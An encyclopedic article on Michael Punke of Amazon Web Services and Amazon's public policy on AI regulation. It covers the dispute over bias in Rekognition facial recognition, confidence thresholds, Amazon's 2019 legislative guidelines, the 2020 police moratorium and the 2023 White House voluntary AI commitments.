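# Michael Punke and Amazon's public policy on AI regulation

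## Punke's career and the dispute over Amazon's facial recognition, 2017 to April 2019

Michael Punke (born 1964) is an American lawyer, novelist and former trade diplomat who became head of global public policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in February 2017. One of AWS's AI services, Rekognition, can match and describe faces. Its sale to police forces set off a long public argument about whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Punke signed two of Amazon's main statements in that argument: a letter to a US senator in August 2018 and a post in February 2019 that proposed guidelines for legislation. Amazon has since taken positions on much broader AI laws through other executives.

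Punke came to the job from trade negotiation. According to the OECD's *Michael Punke*, a conference profile, he was trade counsel on the Senate Finance Committee in 1991 and 1992, held a joint White House post on the staffs of the National Security Council and the National Economic Council from 1993 to 1995, and then advised the Office of the US Trade Representative. From 2000 to 2003 he was a partner at a Washington law firm. He wrote *The Revenant* (2002), a novel about the fur trapper Hugh Glass, early in the morning before work. From 2010 to January 2017 he was Deputy US Trade Representative and ambassador to the World Trade Organization in Geneva, with lead responsibility for all WTO negotiations and for the talks on a transatlantic trade agreement, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Michael Punke*. Because of that post, ethics rules barred him from promoting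 *The Revenant* when Alejandro González Iñárritu's film of it came out in 2015.

### How a face match works

AWS announced Rekognition in 2016. Much of the later dispute was about the difference between its two functions, which are easy to confuse. Facial recognition compares a face with stored faces to identify someone or verify who they are, as when a detective tries to identify a person in a still from a shop camera. Facial analysis estimates attributes of a face, such as gender or age, without identifying anyone. A picture editor might use it to search an archive for people in sunglasses.

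Facial recognition software calculates a similarity score for a pair of faces, and the customer sets a confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the system reports a match. Suppose the detective searches the still against a file of mugshots. With the threshold at 80%, the software returns every mugshot that scores 80 or more. At 99%, it drops those that score below 99. Most of these may be strangers who look like the suspect, but the suspect's own mugshot may be dropped too, if it is ten years old or the camera caught him at a bad angle. Raising the threshold can therefore reduce the number of false matches, but it can't recover a true match the system has missed, and it may cause the system to miss more.

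The chance that a match is right depends not only on its score but also on whether the person is in the database at all and on how many other faces it contains, since more strangers mean more accidental lookalikes. A score of 99% therefore does not mean a 99% chance that the match is right.

### Members of Congress and mugshots

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used Rekognition to compare photos of every sitting member of Congress with a database of 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people whom police had arrested. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the test cost $12.33 and used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. This imbalance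 suggests that the software was more likely to misidentify people of color, but 28 errors are too few to establish that.

Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quoted an AWS spokesperson who considered 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but told police customers to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, then recommended 99% for public safety work in a post of 27 July, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The ACLU replied by citing a June 2017 blog post in which Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had explained how to search arrest photos with Rekognition, using a threshold of 85%.

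In early 2019, a spokesperson for the sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," as Biometric Update reported in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it treated matches only as leads. Its analyst Chris Adzima told the Associated Press that the software picks out the most likely matches from roughly 350,000 mugshots and a human makes the final decision (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). Human review is a real safeguard that the ACLU's test lacked, but the ACLU was stricter about the threshold than Amazon's best-known police customer.

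Three of the misidentified lawmakers, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier, raised the matter with Amazon. Lawmakers wanted to know how the company tested for accuracy and bias and which government agencies used the system, according to The New York Times' *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (2018). Punke wrote to Markey on 20 August 2018 that Amazon had run its own version of the ACLU test, with 850,000 faces instead of 25,000 and a 99% threshold, and found no misidentifications. Wood had already published that result in July, as quoted by The CCTV User Group.

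The two results are compatible, since a system could produce a fair number of false matches at 80% and very few at 99%. Neither side reported how many true matches the software missed. The ACLU was presumably searching for people who were not in its database, so there was little for the software to miss. The omission matters more for Amazon's result, because a system that never reported a match would also have produced no false ones. To judge the advice to use 99%, a police force would need to know how often Rekognition finds the right person at that setting when he is in the database, and whether it finds people of every group equally often. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, Amazon's result of no false matches in 535 searches is also consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 180.

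### The audit of January 2019

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, began testing commercial face software after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a bias audit, or outside test of whether a system makes more errors for some groups than for others. It covered products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They tested gender classification, a facial analysis task, partly because the programs treated it as a choice between two labels, which made performance "particularly easy to assess statistically", according to the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

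For the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on 21 August 2018, the day after Punke's letter to Markey. They added Kairos, a small company, and also Amazon, because Amazon was promoting its software to police. The benchmark consisted of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of people with darker and lighter skin. Each program labelled each face male or female. A group's error rate was the share of its faces labelled wrongly, excluding any the program failed to detect.

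| Company | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | not tested | 31.37 points |
| Kairos | 6.60% | not tested | 22.50 points |
| IBM | about 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | about 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | about 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |

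Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men, a gap not visible in its overall error rate of 8.66%. The three companies named in *Gender Shades* all improved within months, so the technology of the day was capable of the task. Buolamwini told O'Brien that the auditors were surprised to find Amazon a year behind its competitors.

### Amazon's replies and the researchers' answers

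Wood responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* the day after the press reported on the study. He called the work misleading. His main complaints were that Buolamwini and Raji had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, had used an outdated version of the software, and had not disclosed a confidence threshold.

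In February, Punke set out Amazon's proposed guidelines for legislation in an AWS post, *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. In one paragraph about the outside tests, he wrote that Amazon had shown in each case that the testers used the service improperly, and that these groups had "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available". He named no group and did not repeat Wood's points about the task or the version. Later accounts often conflate the two men's arguments.

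Buolamwini replied to Wood at length on Medium. A group of AI researchers then published an open letter defending her and Raji, which the press reported on 3 April 2019. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Tech By Turing Award Winner* (2019) counted 26 signatories, and more than 70 had signed by June. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Some signatories worked for Amazon's competitors, and one, Gebru, had co-written the earlier audit. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* quoted the letter as calling "Dr. Wood and Mr. Punke's response" disappointing.

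Wood had a valid point that guessing gender and matching faces are different tasks. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean Rekognition has a 31% chance of mistaking one woman for another. Software could label a woman as male and still match her correctly to her own photograph, because matching relies on features that distinguish one face from another. Wood could also support the objection by quoting the auditors' stated aim to "expose performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint about the press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019).

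But Wood went further and wrote that the two functions were "completely different" in their underlying technology and training data. The signatories disputed this, writing that many machine learning researchers consider the two closely related and that developers can train facial analysis models on facial recognition data, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Only Amazon knew how far this was true of Rekognition. The signatories concluded only that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other". Their reasoning is sound, because a company whose photographs or testing habits neglect darker-skinned women in one feature will probably neglect them in others. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, submitted to the House oversight committee that May, Buolamwini (2019) added that a random guess at gender is right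 half the time, whereas a search through thousands or millions of faces is much less likely to find the right one by chance.

So the gender result was a good reason to test Rekognition's matching by skin type, but it could not replace that test. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested matching in 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, it found false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and African-American women were often the worst affected. Rekognition was not among the algorithms tested, but the result is still strong evidence against the idea that bias in gender labels has no bearing on identification.

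Gender labels can also matter directly to police. Buolamwini pointed out that if an investigator uses them to narrow a search, a woman whom the software labels male will be left out of a search for women or included in a search for men.

Wood was right that Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the audit and before its publication. But Amazon was selling the audited version in August, to police and other customers, and Buolamwini asked how many of them had since moved to the new one. Wood also described a new test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, which found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. He gave no error rates. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported the signatories' objection that ethnicity is a poor stand-in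 for skin type. The objection was reasonable, because "Hispanic" or "South Asian" covers a wide range of skin tones, and an average over the whole group could hide poor accuracy on darker skin. Amazon may well have fixed the problem by November, but nobody outside the company could tell from Wood's post.

The auditors had set no confidence threshold. They counted whichever of the two labels scored higher, however low the score. This makes a large difference to the error rate. IBM, in its own replication of the earlier audit, reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women when it counted only results above 99% confidence, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97% counting all results. Wood was therefore right that an error rate means little unless the threshold is known. Yet the lower figure is no fairer than the higher one. A threshold excludes faces the software classifies with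 low confidence, and if most of those faces belong to darker-skinned women, the disparity remains as missing results instead of wrong ones. Buolamwini added that a wrong answer can get a high confidence score and that users often keep the default settings. Wood's 99% recommendation was also for police matching faces, not for anyone labelling gender.

### The charge of withheld data

Punke's complaint about "training data" is puzzling as worded, because people who audit a commercial product do not train it, and Rekognition's training data was Amazon's. He presumably meant the test images, and that complaint applies differently to his two likely targets.

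Punke's criticism mostly fails against Buolamwini and Raji. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, submitted to the House science committee in June, Buolamwini (2019) accused Wood and Punke by name of trying to discredit the research with "verifiably false claims". She wrote that her method had been public since her 2017 master's thesis and was set out again in the 2018 paper. Anyone could obtain the images for non-commercial use. Researchers at IBM and Microsoft, who could not accept those terms, built comparable image sets from the published guidelines and got comparable results. Punke's criticism does have a little merit, since the licence would have been as awkward for Amazon as for its rivals, and the team had shared the benchmark with no company until the second audit was over. Still, the licence did not amount to a refusal, and two competitors had found a way around it.

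The ACLU is a closer fit. It disclosed its parameters, which were the number of photos and Amazon's own default settings. However, its published account described the 25,000 arrest photos only as publicly available and did not identify them. The ACLU answered doubts about the test by reporting that an independent expert had verified it. That lends the test some support, but it did not let Amazon check the 28 matches.

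Amazon was no more open, as Wood and Punke released neither the set of 850,000 faces nor the set of 12,000. Buolamwini complained that nobody could assess the results for bias without a demographic breakdown of Amazon's test images. Punke also wrote that Amazon had "re-created" the outside tests correctly and found the technology more accurate and less biased than manual, human processes. Weeks earlier, Wood had written that AWS could not reproduce the audit's results. None of the tests that either man described compared Rekognition with a human being.

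An Amazon spokeswoman responded to the open letter by repeating that the company had since updated Rekognition and had found no differences in error rates by gender and race in similar tests, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. This did not answer the signatories' main demand, that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to the police. Punke had written that Amazon supported a law to protect civil rights in the use of facial recognition. The signatories replied that Amazon should stop the sales because no such law existed.

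## The February 2019 guidelines, Amazon's draft law and the police moratorium

In a post on the AWS blog on 7 February 2019, Punke offered lawmakers five guidelines for regulating facial recognition and argued for a national law instead of a ban. The United States then had no federal law specifically on the technology. GeekWire reported that Washington state's legislature was working on a privacy bill that would regulate it and that an official in San Francisco had proposed banning it.

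Most of the duties in the guidelines would fall on Amazon's customers, especially the police, and few of them were binding at the time. AWS has since written some of them into its contracts. The last row of the table lists Punke's separate call for standardized testing, which GeekWire counted as a sixth guideline.

| Guideline | Who would have to act | Force in February 2019 | AWS's AI service terms, May 2026 |
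|---|---|---|---|
| Obey existing law, including civil rights law | All customers | Binding, by law and by contract | Binding |
| Have a person review matches | Police | Recommended | Binding |
| Use a 99% confidence threshold | Police | Recommended | No threshold |
| Publish regular transparency reports | Police | Encouraged | Binding in a looser form |
| Post notices where cameras use facial recognition | Shops and other premises | Supported, perhaps through a national law | Customers must give legally adequate privacy notices |
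| Develop standardized tests | Vendors, researchers and standards bodies | Supported | No testing duty |

### What the guidelines asked for

The guideline on existing law added no new duty. Punke named the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, and pointed out that AWS could cut off customers who broke the law. He conceded that it might be unclear how such laws apply to facial recognition and offered to help lawmakers clarify them. This uncertainty is much of the difficulty, because a police force can obey every settled rule and still not know whether it needs a warrant to track someone's face across a city's cameras.

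Punke wrote that officers should check a match themselves before deciding to interview or detain anyone, and should weigh it alongside other evidence. He saw no need for such a check when unlocking a phone or an office door. The software selects the faces most like the suspect's, which weakens human review because the wrong ones are hard to reject. *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, compares the problem to a police lineup. Good practice in a lineup is to warn witnesses that the suspect may be absent, because otherwise they tend to pick the closest likeness.

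The transparency reports would disclose whether and how a police force used facial recognition and what safeguards it had. Punke did not ask for the reports to include the threshold, the number of searches or the number of mistakes. POGO wanted agencies to disclose their thresholds and the law to require independent testing before police used any system.

In his guideline on notice, Punke supported visible written signs in premises such as shops and restaurants. He also backed a national framework for video facial recognition in these places, with the same notice rules as for ordinary surveillance cameras.

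Testing was the one subject that would have required work from Amazon itself. Punke supported independent standards from bodies such as NIST, including tests suited to cloud software, but he did not promise to submit Rekognition to any of them. Five years later, NIST confirmed that Amazon had not voluntarily submitted its algorithms, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon eventually published one outside result in an AWS fact sheet from October 2024, *Rekognition face matching*. It gives figures from iBeta, a NIST-accredited laboratory, for six groups divided by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the software recognised at least 99.97% of true matches in every group. The auditors had asked for this kind of evidence in 2019, but iBeta used sharp, well-lit photographs, and police often have to work from poorer images.

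AWS rewrote its contract terms in early 2020 after consulting police customers and civil society groups, according to Amazon's 2022 proxy statement. Under AWS's service terms of May 2026, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before a law enforcement agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must also publish a description of their use and safeguards, but they largely decide what it contains. One term, which goes beyond anything in Punke's post, bars police from using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review such as a warrant, except in an emergency.

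### Testing the 99% threshold

AWS never made the 99% threshold a contract term. It still recommends 99% for public safety work and lets customers choose the setting. Had Congress copied Punke's guideline word for word, the law would only have recommended 99%, and a police force could lawfully have kept the default of 80%.

Suppose that, at a given threshold, the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of strangers it compares. A detective searches a still against 350,000 mugshots, about the number in Washington County's file. The expected number of false matches is 350,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.35. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.999999 to the power of 350,000, or about 70%, so about 30% of searches would return at least one stranger.

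Now suppose the software finds the right man nine times in ten when his mugshot is in the file, and that half the people the detective looks for are in it. A hundred searches produce 45 correct matches and about 35 false ones, so a match is right 56% of the time. If only one suspect in ten is in the file, there are nine correct matches and still about 35 false ones, so a match is right about 20% of the time. Every match in both cases passed the same threshold, so the score alone cannot show how likely a match is to be right.

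Real errors are not independent, because a man with a common sort of face may match several strangers while most people match none. For the same average number of false matches per search, fewer searches would return any, but those that did would return more.

One in a million is a plausible false match rate for Rekognition at its lower settings. At an 80% threshold, the ACLU got 28 false matches from about 13 million comparisons, roughly two per million. At 95%, iBeta found up to 1.2 per million in the group with the highest rate. At 99%, the rate seems to be far lower. Amazon reported no false matches in its own version of the ACLU test, which involved some 455 million comparisons, whereas a rate of one per million would have produced about 455. That result supports Punke's advice, at least for clear portraits, though it doesn't account for the correct matches that a high threshold misses.

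But the advice helps only if police follow it, and the sheriff's office in Washington County set no threshold. According to POGO, Amazon had worked with the office on a system that returned the closest faces in the file however low they scored. If a suspect was not in the file, the search would return only the wrong people, and the officer would have to recognize that none of them matched. POGO also found that Amazon had publicly told police to use high thresholds while privately encouraging them to use lower ones for investigative work.

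Amazon could have gone beyond a recommendation by changing the default setting for police customers. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California and one of the 28, asked the company three times in 2019 why it sold Rekognition to police with an option to run it at 80%. *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (Gomez, 2020) listed the question among those Amazon had not adequately answered.

### The argument against a ban

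Punke opposed prohibition on principle, writing, "New technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse." He added that in more than two years of selling Rekognition, Amazon had not received a single report of misuse by law enforcement.

The record is weak evidence, because few people could have made such a report. Someone whom police question after a false match may never learn that the police used software, or whose software it was. Gomez had asked whether Amazon audited police use, and was still asking in June 2020. When Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, later made a version of the same claim, Biometric Update's *Short Amazon's facial recognition ban, go long on selling Rekognition to cops* similarly argued that outsiders had to take his word for it. Amazon did tell shareholders in 2022 that it ran a channel for reporting abuse, reviewed every report and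 had turned away customers whose plans would break its rules.

Amazon evidently counted a use of Rekognition as misuse only if it broke the law or the contract, and ignoring the 99% recommendation broke neither. Washington County used Rekognition in a way that Punke's guideline advised against, yet Biometric Update reported that an Amazon spokesperson held the county up as a good example of how the technology could help police.

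Punke listed uses that few people would want to lose, such as finding missing children and trafficking victims, and a total ban would end those along with the dangerous ones. Jassy made the same case at a conference in June 2019, adding that the country would be "in trouble" if its government lacked technology that private companies had. Hellmann (2019), in *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology*, also reported Jassy's promise to bar customers who misused the service. Their argument is a good one against banning every use, but it is less persuasive against a ban on police searches alone, or against a pause until someone had tested the software under police conditions.

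Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington welcomed Jassy's support for federal legislation but told Hellmann that the communities most exposed to face surveillance should be able to refuse it before anyone discusses how to use it well. Punke's guidelines did not offer that choice or limit the crimes or suspects for which police could run a search. Seattle's police had adopted such a limit in 2014, with advice from the ACLU of Washington, and could search only for someone they reasonably suspected of criminal activity.

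### A draft law that never appeared

Jassy wanted Congress to act soon, for both commercial and civic reasons. TechRadar's *Amazon pledges support for future government work* quotes him as saying that otherwise there could be "50 different laws in 50 different states".

On 25 September 2019 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, told reporters that the company was drafting rules for facial recognition. According to Gizmodo, Amazon planned to write its own version of federal legislation and persuade lawmakers to adopt as much of it as possible. Bezos said the technology had "really positive uses, so you don't want to put the brakes on it", but also potential for abuse. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon wants to write facial recognition rules* noted that he gave no details.

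Amazon appears never to have published its draft law, so outsiders cannot compare it with the February guidelines. The evidence connecting Punke with the draft is circumstantial. He ran public policy for the part of Amazon that sold Rekognition, and Gizmodo called his February post the closest thing to a published plan. But Bezos credited the work to Amazon's public policy team without naming anyone, and Punke's author page on the AWS machine learning blog lists only the February post.

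Campaigners saw the project as a way to protect sales. Fight for the Future's *Jeff Bezos brazenly admits Amazon wants to write its own facial recognition* (2019) called the industry's requests for regulation "a trap", arguing that weak rules would calm the public and speed up adoption without hurting profits. The guidelines give this reading some support, since a vendor could have followed all of them without losing a lawful customer. But Punke did not ask Congress to override local bans. Companies also have an honest reason to want national rules, because a vendor that restrains itself alone can lose business to one that doesn't. The published evidence fits both motives. A draft would have helped distinguish them, for instance by showing whether Amazon wanted federal law to displace stricter city and state rules.

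### The moratorium of June 2020

On 10 June 2020, sixteen months after Punke's post, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's facial recognition for a year. The announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, was two paragraphs long and unsigned. Amazon wrote that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give it enough time to do so. Organisations that used Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families could keep using it.

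This explained the length of the pause better than its timing. The police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May had set off protests across the country, and IBM and Microsoft also pulled back from police facial recognition in June. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) reported that Amazon did not say why it had acted then. *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020) reported that some campaigners dismissed the move as a "public relations stunt". The ACLU welcomed it but noted that it had taken Amazon two years.

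Six days later, Gomez wrote to Bezos to ask whether the pause covered existing contracts and federal bodies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and whether Amazon would submit Rekognition to NIST before sales resumed. Amazon soon added a narrower version of the pause to its service terms, which partly answered these questions. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced archived copies of the terms and found no moratorium on 24 June. By 26 June the terms included one, limited to police use in criminal investigations. The original announcement had no such limit.

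In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. It gave no reason, according to WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. The AWS terms of May 2026 still contain the moratorium, with an exception for finding missing persons.

### Federal agencies and Congress since then

The moratorium applies to "police departments", which the terms do not define. The rules on human review and disclosure apply to any "Law Enforcement Agency", which the terms define as a government body devoted mainly to criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. The FBI arguably fits that definition but is not a police department. If so, it could use Rekognition to match faces in a criminal case as long as it followed the rules. The wording leaves the gap that Gomez had asked about, though Amazon may simply have kept the 2020 rules in place for when the moratorium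 ends.

That gap became a public issue in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed Project Tyr, an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition. Its stated aim was to find items "containing nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. Rekognition can do much of that without comparing faces, and neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI had access to face matching. An Amazon spokesperson told FedScoop that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, and Amazon's reply left the question open. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, told FedScoop that any supply of Rekognition to the department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise.

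Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's biometric services to UK law enforcement despite the moratorium. Amazon maintains that it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

The moratorium does not cover military use. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an AWS data centre in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not show what threshold or human review the department applied. AWS responded that it could not see customers' workloads. If that is true of customers in general, AWS cannot check whether a police force reviews its matches and must rely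 on complaints.

Congress has not passed the law that Amazon said its moratorium would allow time for. On 25 September 2026 five Democrats, including Senator Edward Markey, whom Punke had written to in 2018, reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies acquiring biometric surveillance systems. The bill would also make some federal grants to states conditional on matching bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026). Punke's guidelines had the opposite default, that the police may use facial recognition unless a law forbids it.

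## Amazon's voluntary commitments and calls for federal AI rules, 2023 and 2024

By 2023 the argument over AI rules had widened from facial recognition to include generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. AWS offered customers generative models, including Amazon's own Titan family. On 21 July 2023 Amazon and six other companies made eight promises to the White House about developing more powerful models. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, represented Amazon there, as Yao (2023) reported in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*.

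### Who spoke for Amazon

Punke appears to have made no public statement on the White House commitments or on general AI rules. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and senior vice president for global public policy, made most of the company's case, speaking for all of Amazon and not only AWS. Andrew DeVore, an associate general counsel, defended the commitments at a conference in Aspen, Colorado. Nicole Foster, director of global AI and Canada public policy at AWS, was the main speaker for that division. She testified to Canada's parliament and signed AWS's post on AI regulation, *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation*.

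Punke's division covered AI. Amazon's job advertisement *Principal, AWS Global AI Public Policy, AWS Global AI/ML Policy* places the AI policy team inside AWS Global Public Policy, under a director whose title nearly matches Foster's. Punke may well have approved what Foster told governments, but this is a guess based on the organisational structure. Another vice president, Shannon Kellogg, leads AWS's policy work in the Americas, including on AI, according to George Mason University's *Shannon Kellogg*.

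It is unclear whether Punke still holds the post in 2026. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as current, but it names his manager as Jay Carney, who left Amazon in 2022.

### The promises of July 2023

The White House grouped the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. They include red-teaming, which means attacking a model as a hostile user would to find out what harm it could do. The companies also agreed to treat model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as core intellectual property, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

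The last column of the table comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

| Group | What Amazon promised | What an outsider could check | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | Only what Amazon publishes about the tests | 1 of 3 |
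| Safety testing | Work toward sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Membership of joint bodies, but little of what members share | 3 of 4 |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft and insiders | Published security policies | 1 of 3 |
| Security | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | The rules of its reward schemes | 1 of 2 |
| Transparency | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | The output itself, with a detection tool | 4 of 4 |
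| Transparency | Report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | The reports | 6 of 7 |
| Research | Prioritize research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Published research | 3 of 4 |
| Research | Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Announced projects | 1 of 3 |

The promises about models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Titan as examples of the existing frontier. Under the strict wording, Amazon could have released a successor to Titan without red-teaming it if the model was less powerful than GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House instead compared new models with each company's own best model. That is a better test for a company behind the leaders, but it isn't clear that the change applied to the first seven signatories.

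The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments called for some outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable (carried in Fortune as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I*, 2023). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made the same point in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its own practices, so a public promise carries some legal risk. But it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "work toward" sharing information.

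The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until Congress legislated, and the companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained in place.

### What Amazon did

Much of what Amazon cited on the day of the announcement already existed, so it can't be evidence that the commitments changed anything. Amazon pointed to its AI Service Cards, launched in 2022, which describe the intended uses and limits of AWS services. It also pointed to a tool for measuring bias, security scanning in its coding assistant, and Titan's filters for hateful or violent content. Amazon called the commitments "aligned with" its existing approach.

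In late 2023 Amazon joined a consortium on AI safety set up by NIST and pledged $5 million in compute credits to the new US AI Safety Institute to help it develop ways of testing the safety of large models. This support was useful for research on testing, but it did not subject Amazon's own models to testing. Amazon said in its announcement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium.

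A year after the White House meeting, Amazon reported that it was embedding invisible watermarks, which software can detect, in the output of its image generator. A watermark can show that a picture came from Amazon's tool, but a picture without one may still have come from another image generator. Amazon also counted more than ten service cards, more than 70 "responsible AI" features and more than 500 papers and posts. These counts measure activity, and a reader would learn more from a single result, such as how often Titan gave dangerous instructions before and after Amazon added a safeguard.

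Wang and colleagues gave Amazon 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%. Amazon tied with Meta for fifth among 16 companies, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The average was 53%. Amazon got credit for internal red-teaming but not for independent testing, the part the White House had advertised most prominently. It also got no credit for covering all the dangers the commitment listed, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

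Amazon also received no point for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, for agreements that let the AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. All 16 companies, including Amazon, received a point for belonging to a forum because they were members of the NIST consortium.

Amazon's score of 66.7% is roughly the share of the promises on which it had published something adequate, and the share it kept could be higher or lower. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and except for the reporting commitment, no company had promised to publish anything. Amazon may have hired outside red-teamers without disclosing it, and it has an obvious reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. But the researchers were generous in giving credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked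 against it. The wording was also so loose that two scorers, working separately, agreed on only about 76% of the initial scores.

### The case for federal rules aimed at uses

In 2024 Amazon asked for legislation as well as voluntary promises. It wrote that the federal government should take the lead, because state legislatures had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year and a patchwork of state rules would follow. Jassy had made the same complaint about facial recognition in 2019. Outside the industry, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who shared the Aspen panel with DeVore, said at least 40 states had proposed AI measures and called the result "hell, from a forecasting standpoint for businesses". Amazon's argument leads towards federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by a national one, because a federal law that left state laws in place would only add to the patchwork.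 Amazon did not say outright that Congress should override state laws.

Amazon wanted the rules to be risk-based, meaning strict for dangerous uses and light for harmless ones. According to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*, Zapolsky told a technology policy summit in early 2024 that lawmakers should first spell out "what's the bad thing you're trying to stop" and then work backwards to a rule that would stop it. He put decisions about health, safety and civil rights in the high-risk group. A hospital that used a model to decide which patients to treat first would therefore face demanding rules, while a shop that used the same model to recommend shoes would face hardly any. He warned against regulating risks that did not yet exist, since a premature rule might also block uses that save lives.

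Foster made a related argument in Ottawa on 7 February 2024, before a parliamentary committee studying a bill that would have created a general AI law for Canada. She objected to regulating AI "horizontally", with one law for every industry, which she called "incredibly challenging". She denied that the companies wanted no regulation and suggested that government could act faster through existing legislation where speed mattered, according to openparliament.ca (2024), a record of the proceedings. Her argument has some merit, since a bank that refuses loans on racial grounds breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and a banking regulator knows more about loans than a new AI agency would.

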